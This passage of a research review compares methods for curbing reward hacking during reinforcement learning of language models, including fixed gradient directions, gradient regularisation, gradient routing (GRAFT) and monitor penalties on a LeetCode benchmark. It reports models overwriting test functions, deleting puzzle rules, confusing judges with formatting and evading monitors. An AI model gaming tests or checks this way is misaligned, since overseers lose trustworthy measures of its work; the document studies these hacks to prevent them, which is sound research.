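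The table stops just before the last step at which ranks 5 and 10 were reportedly free of hacking, so it doesn't show what happened to their true reward afterwards. For rank 1, it gives no true reward for the second half of the 400 steps. The weights also hadn't moved far by step 190, when the number of steps times the learning rate was about 0.002, compared with 0.3 for CWAC's full-weight runs on refusals. The experiment therefore shows that fixed directions can hold off a hack the model normally learns quickly, but it hardly tests whether they stop working once the weights have moved far.

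Increasing the number of open output directions per matrix from one to ten seems to have shortened the delay, even though the gradient passed through each direction at reduced strength. This is discouraging for blocking, because a block on ten output directions would leave roughly two thousand open. Any advantage would have to come from choosing exactly the right ten to close.

### Whether drift causes hacking

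Deng and colleagues arrived at their method by measuring how the direction of the weight change shifts during training. For each matrix, they took the strongest output direction of the total change at step 20 and at step 80 and computed the cosine between them. It averaged around 0.8 for nearly every type of matrix in a clean run, but was about 0.2 lower in a hacking run and sometimes fell below 0.1 in the worst layers. The overlap between the top five directions showed the same pattern.

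They conclude that hacking arises when training drifts away from a stable direction, but I don't think the measurement can rule out that the hacking causes the drift.

Hacking took over by about step 50, between the two checkpoints. When a model switches from solving problems to copying answers, its weight change gains a new component. This component rotates the strongest direction, whether or not the rotation helped cause the switch.

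Two further measurements would help separate cause from effect. Computing the cosine every few steps would show whether the turn comes before the first rise in copying. A clean run that switched from algebra to geometry at step 50 would show how far any new task turns the direction. The hacking run may also have moved further, and the comparison has no control for noise between two estimates at the same weights.

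The projection experiment is better evidence because it intervenes on the directions. Holding them fixed delayed hacking, but the constraint removes almost all movement, so the delay could come from preventing drift or from limiting the model's learning in general.

Even the clean run's direction changed considerably. The directions at steps 20 and 80 have a cosine of 0.8, so 0.6 of the length of the step-80 direction is perpendicular to the step-20 direction. The total change at step 80 includes the first 20 steps, so the later movement probably turned more than that. A fixed constraint that permits only the original trusted directions would then gradually block changes the model needs to learn the task without the hack. Deng and colleagues report positive results from updating the trusted directions during training, but they haven't published numbers. New directions from fresh supervised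 steps on clean data should stay free of the hack, whereas directions taken from the reinforcement learning run itself could include it.

### Fixed hacking directions in activations

No published experiment seems to have removed a fixed set of hacking directions from the gradients during reinforcement learning. The closest attempts used a fixed direction in the model's activations.

*From Rebound to Remedy* tried this with its shortcut direction, in the setting where the model can rewrite the test function. While the model wrote its attempts during training, the researchers removed any positive component of its activations along that direction. They compared this with a method called Advantage Modification, which leaves the activations alone and lowers the reward. It scores each attempt by its component along the shortcut direction, converts the score to a number of standard deviations z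 above the group's average, and replaces the reward r with

r − α · max(z, 0).

With their setting of α = 2, a successful hack that scores 1.5 standard deviations above average has its reward cut from 3.5 to 0.5, the same as an honest attempt that compiles but fails. The penalty applies only to above-average scores, so the model gains nothing by pushing its score far below average.

Advantage Modification suppressed hacking more robustly than removing the direction did. A stale direction is unlikely to explain the difference, since both methods used the same direction, and it had a cosine of at least 0.99 with the one recomputed after ordinary training and after training that led to hacking. (The researchers didn't report this check for the runs where the direction was removed.) A likelier reason is that removing the direction changes only how the model writes, whereas a block on gradients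 would at least act on the weights. Any hack the model still produces earns its full reward, and the resulting update can strengthen it.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* tested the opposite operation, preventative steering, which adds a fixed hacking direction to the activations during training, so that the weights have less need to learn the behaviour, and removes it afterwards. In 13.6% of their answers to a separate set of coding problems, the steered models replaced the tests with ones that always pass. The rate was 26.3% for models trained with no intervention and 0.5% before training. With three runs each, the reduction from steering is only slightly larger than its standard error. The steered models also solved 36% of the problems, down from 60% before training.

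### Penalising steep gradients

Gradient regularisation needs no list of directions and no examples of hacking. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that many hacks exploit sharp peaks in the reward. For example, a language model that grades answers may give a wrong answer full marks because of odd formatting, but give a slightly different answer nothing. If the true reward changes smoothly between similar answers, a sudden jump in the measured reward means the measurement is wrong somewhere nearby.

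Their method therefore maximises

J(θ) − γ‖∇J(θ)‖²,

where J is the average measured reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To avoid computing second derivatives, it takes the gradient g at the current weights, moves a small distance ε along it and computes a second gradient g′ there. The difference (g′ − g)/ε shows how the slope is changing, and the method subtracts a multiple of it from the update.

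A simple model shows when this should stop a hack. Suppose that training can adjust only the probability p of hacking, through a single weight z with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and that hacking earns R more than the alternative. The gradient is then Rp(1 − p), and with a penalty of strength c the weight moves at a rate of

Rp(1 − p) × [1 − cRp(1 − p)(1 − 2p)].

The penalty slows hacking while p, the share of attempts that hack, is below one half, and speeds it up after that. The term it subtracts is largest at p = 0.21, where p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) is 0.096. If cR is below about 10.4, hacking still takes over, only later. At cR = 12, hacking rises to about 13% of attempts and stops there. Once every attempt in a group hacks successfully, the rewards are all equal, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero.

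The experiments include a clear success. Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics, once with a program checking the answers and once with a small language model judging them. The table gives accuracy on the test problems in per cent. The KL penalty, a common precaution, discourages the model from moving its answer probabilities too far from the original model's.

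| | 0.5B, program | 1.5B, program | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without regularisation, the models learned to add extra brackets and invented formatting tags that confused the judge, and the larger model's accuracy collapsed. The gradient norm rose as the hacking began. Regularisation also helped slightly where there was little to exploit, perhaps because the reward for correct formatting no longer drew training away from the mathematics.

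The same method failed in Deng and colleagues' experiment, where the true reward had fallen to zero by the second epoch. They may have set the penalty too low. But the method also seems likely to miss copying an answer from the prompt, since that hack works on every problem and should survive small changes to the weights. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour a flat region where the reward is wrong. Overwriting a test function probably creates such a region too, because the replacement passes any solution.

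Regularisation adds little computation. On eight GPUs, it lengthened the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds per step. Choosing how strongly to regularise is harder. Ackermann and colleagues searched over several values for each model, and a developer who can't measure the true reward may not know which value worked.

They also tried resetting the KL penalty's reference, normally the original model, to the current model at regular intervals. On a summarisation task, this raised the share of summaries preferred to a human-written reference from 62.2% to 78.1% for a model with a billion weights, and no penalty strength with a fixed reference did as well. They attribute the gain to flatter regions of the reward. Resetting made no real difference for the strongest of the four models they tested.

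### Routing hacks into removable weights

Gradient routing lets the model learn to hack, but only in weights that the developer later deletes. GRAFT, the version built for reinforcement learning, freezes the original model and adds two sets of extra neurons to every layer, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter. Training then works as follows:

1. The model writes its attempts with both adapters switched on, and a monitor flags those that look like hacks.
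2. Unflagged attempts update both adapters. Flagged attempts update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
3. The model also practises on a separate "anchor" task without the loophole, using and updating only the retain adapter.
4. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

The doubling keeps the overall push towards flagged hacks about the same as in ordinary training. Without it, the monitor would weaken that push and so act like a penalty, which would favour hacks the monitor misses.

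GRAFT also changes how it scores attempts. In the earlier example of one successful hack and three honest failures, subtracting the group's mean reward gives each failure a score of −0.75. If the hack updates only the forget adapter, the retain adapter is trained only on negative scores. GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of the mean, which is then 0.5, so the honest failures score zero.

Adam rescales each adapter's gradient, which would undo the routing strengths. GRAFT avoids this by estimating the typical gradient size as if there were no routing, an approach close to Hu and colleagues' remedy for partial projection.

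The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on a puzzle in which it must combine given integers into a target number and return both its solution and the code that checks it. It can cheat by making the check always pass, by deleting the rule that each integer may appear only once, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor caught every case of the first kind and none of the others. The researchers had first fine-tuned the model on examples that included some cheating, so it began with a hack rate of 4.7%.

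Penalising flagged attempts stopped the model from making the check always pass, but the model deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, the model hacked in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. Deleting the forget adapter brought the rate down to 1.6%, and the share of puzzles solved rose from 60.2% before training to 79.2%. A control that trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one still hacked in about 22% of attempts, so the routing caused most of the difference.

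Hacks that the monitor couldn't detect never became common. The paper suggests that detected hacks were already earning the reward, so the model had little to gain from finding others.

This can't be the whole explanation, because routing also worked in supervised training, where the model doesn't explore. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of coding agents, half of which contained hacks, and labelled only a fifth of the hacking records. When instructed to cheat, the model trained with routing cheated on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for the model without fine-tuning and about 80% for the control trained without routing. However, the researchers trained only one model per method, and most of these models rarely cheated without the instruction.

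GRAFT resembles a fixed constraint in that flagged attempts can move the model only along a fixed set of axes, the forget adapter's weights. These axes don't have to match the behaviour gradient, because the developer deletes whatever the model has learned along them. The monitor does have to stay accurate, and it uses the model's current attempts rather than gradients from before training. The July experiment with the vampire control replaced the monitor with a fixed direction, which sorted the model's own answers poorly.

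GRAFT needs a monitor that catches at least some hacks as they happen, and it usually needs an anchor task. Leaving out the anchor task made no significant difference in the number puzzle, but in two of six toy environments it reduced performance on the intended task almost to zero. GRAFT also works poorly if the model comes to produce only hacks, because no legitimate attempts remain to learn from. Since the model hacks throughout training, the training environment must be one where hacking does no harm.

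### The LeetCode benchmark

These experiments used different tasks and models, so their hack rates can't be used to rank the methods. The coding environment behind *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* is available as a common test. *Steering RL Training* (Ariahw, Engels and Nanda, 2025) describes the original version of that environment in detail.

It trains Qwen3-4B on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the solution, but not that the model can overwrite the function by defining its own. An answer counts as a hack if it passes the model's version of the tests and fails the real ones. During evaluation the function has one of ten similar names, so a model that has only memorised "run_tests" doesn't count as having learned the hack.

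Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of answers. In every unprotected run, hacking became the dominant behaviour after about 80 to 100 steps, and by step 200 the model hacked in 79% of answers. Its methods included returning early, printing results without checking them, and testing only the easy examples from the problem statement. In another 14% of answers, it solved the problem but also overwrote the tests.

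The baseline interventions use a monitor to flag suspected hacks, then either penalise them or screen them out by dropping them from the update. With a perfect monitor, a penalty kept hacking at about 0%, while screening let it rise to 0.9%. Screening left in the correct answers that also overwrote the tests, and rewarding those made overwriting more common. A block on gradients might do better here, since it would remove the push towards overwriting no matter which answers it came from.

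Imperfect monitors gave less consistent results. A penalty from a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy prevented hacking in two of three runs. A penalty from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, prevented it in all three, but screening with the same probe prevented it in only two. Screening with a language model as the judge prevented it in only one. Inoculation prompting, which asks for the hack during training and drops the request afterwards, gave only modest and very variable protection.

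*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) extended the benchmark from three runs to ten, each of 400 steps, and added tasks on medical advice and biographies. In the coding task, most runs with simple penalties from a probe or a judge now ended in hacking. Three runs were too few to show this reliably, because a method that works only half the time would still give three clean runs in a row one time in eight. It would give ten in a row only about one time in a thousand.

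Wong and colleagues also explain why a fairly accurate penalty can be enough. With a monitor that is 90% accurate, a hack earns 0.8 on average, because nine times out of ten the penalty cancels the 3 points for passing the tests. An honest attempt earns about 1.25 if 35% of attempts succeed. By the same arithmetic, the two earn the same when honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, and hacking earns more on harder problems. Including easier problems in training reduced hacking, with and without a monitor.

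Testing a fixed block on this benchmark would be fairly cheap. A 200-step run that also records activations costs about $60 in rented computing. Ten runs in each of four conditions (no constraint, a fixed block, a refreshed block and a block on unrelated directions) would cost around $2,400, plus the cost of computing the extra gradients. The directions could come from answers that return early. The model's other ways of faking the tests could then be used to check whether the block also works on hacks outside its examples.
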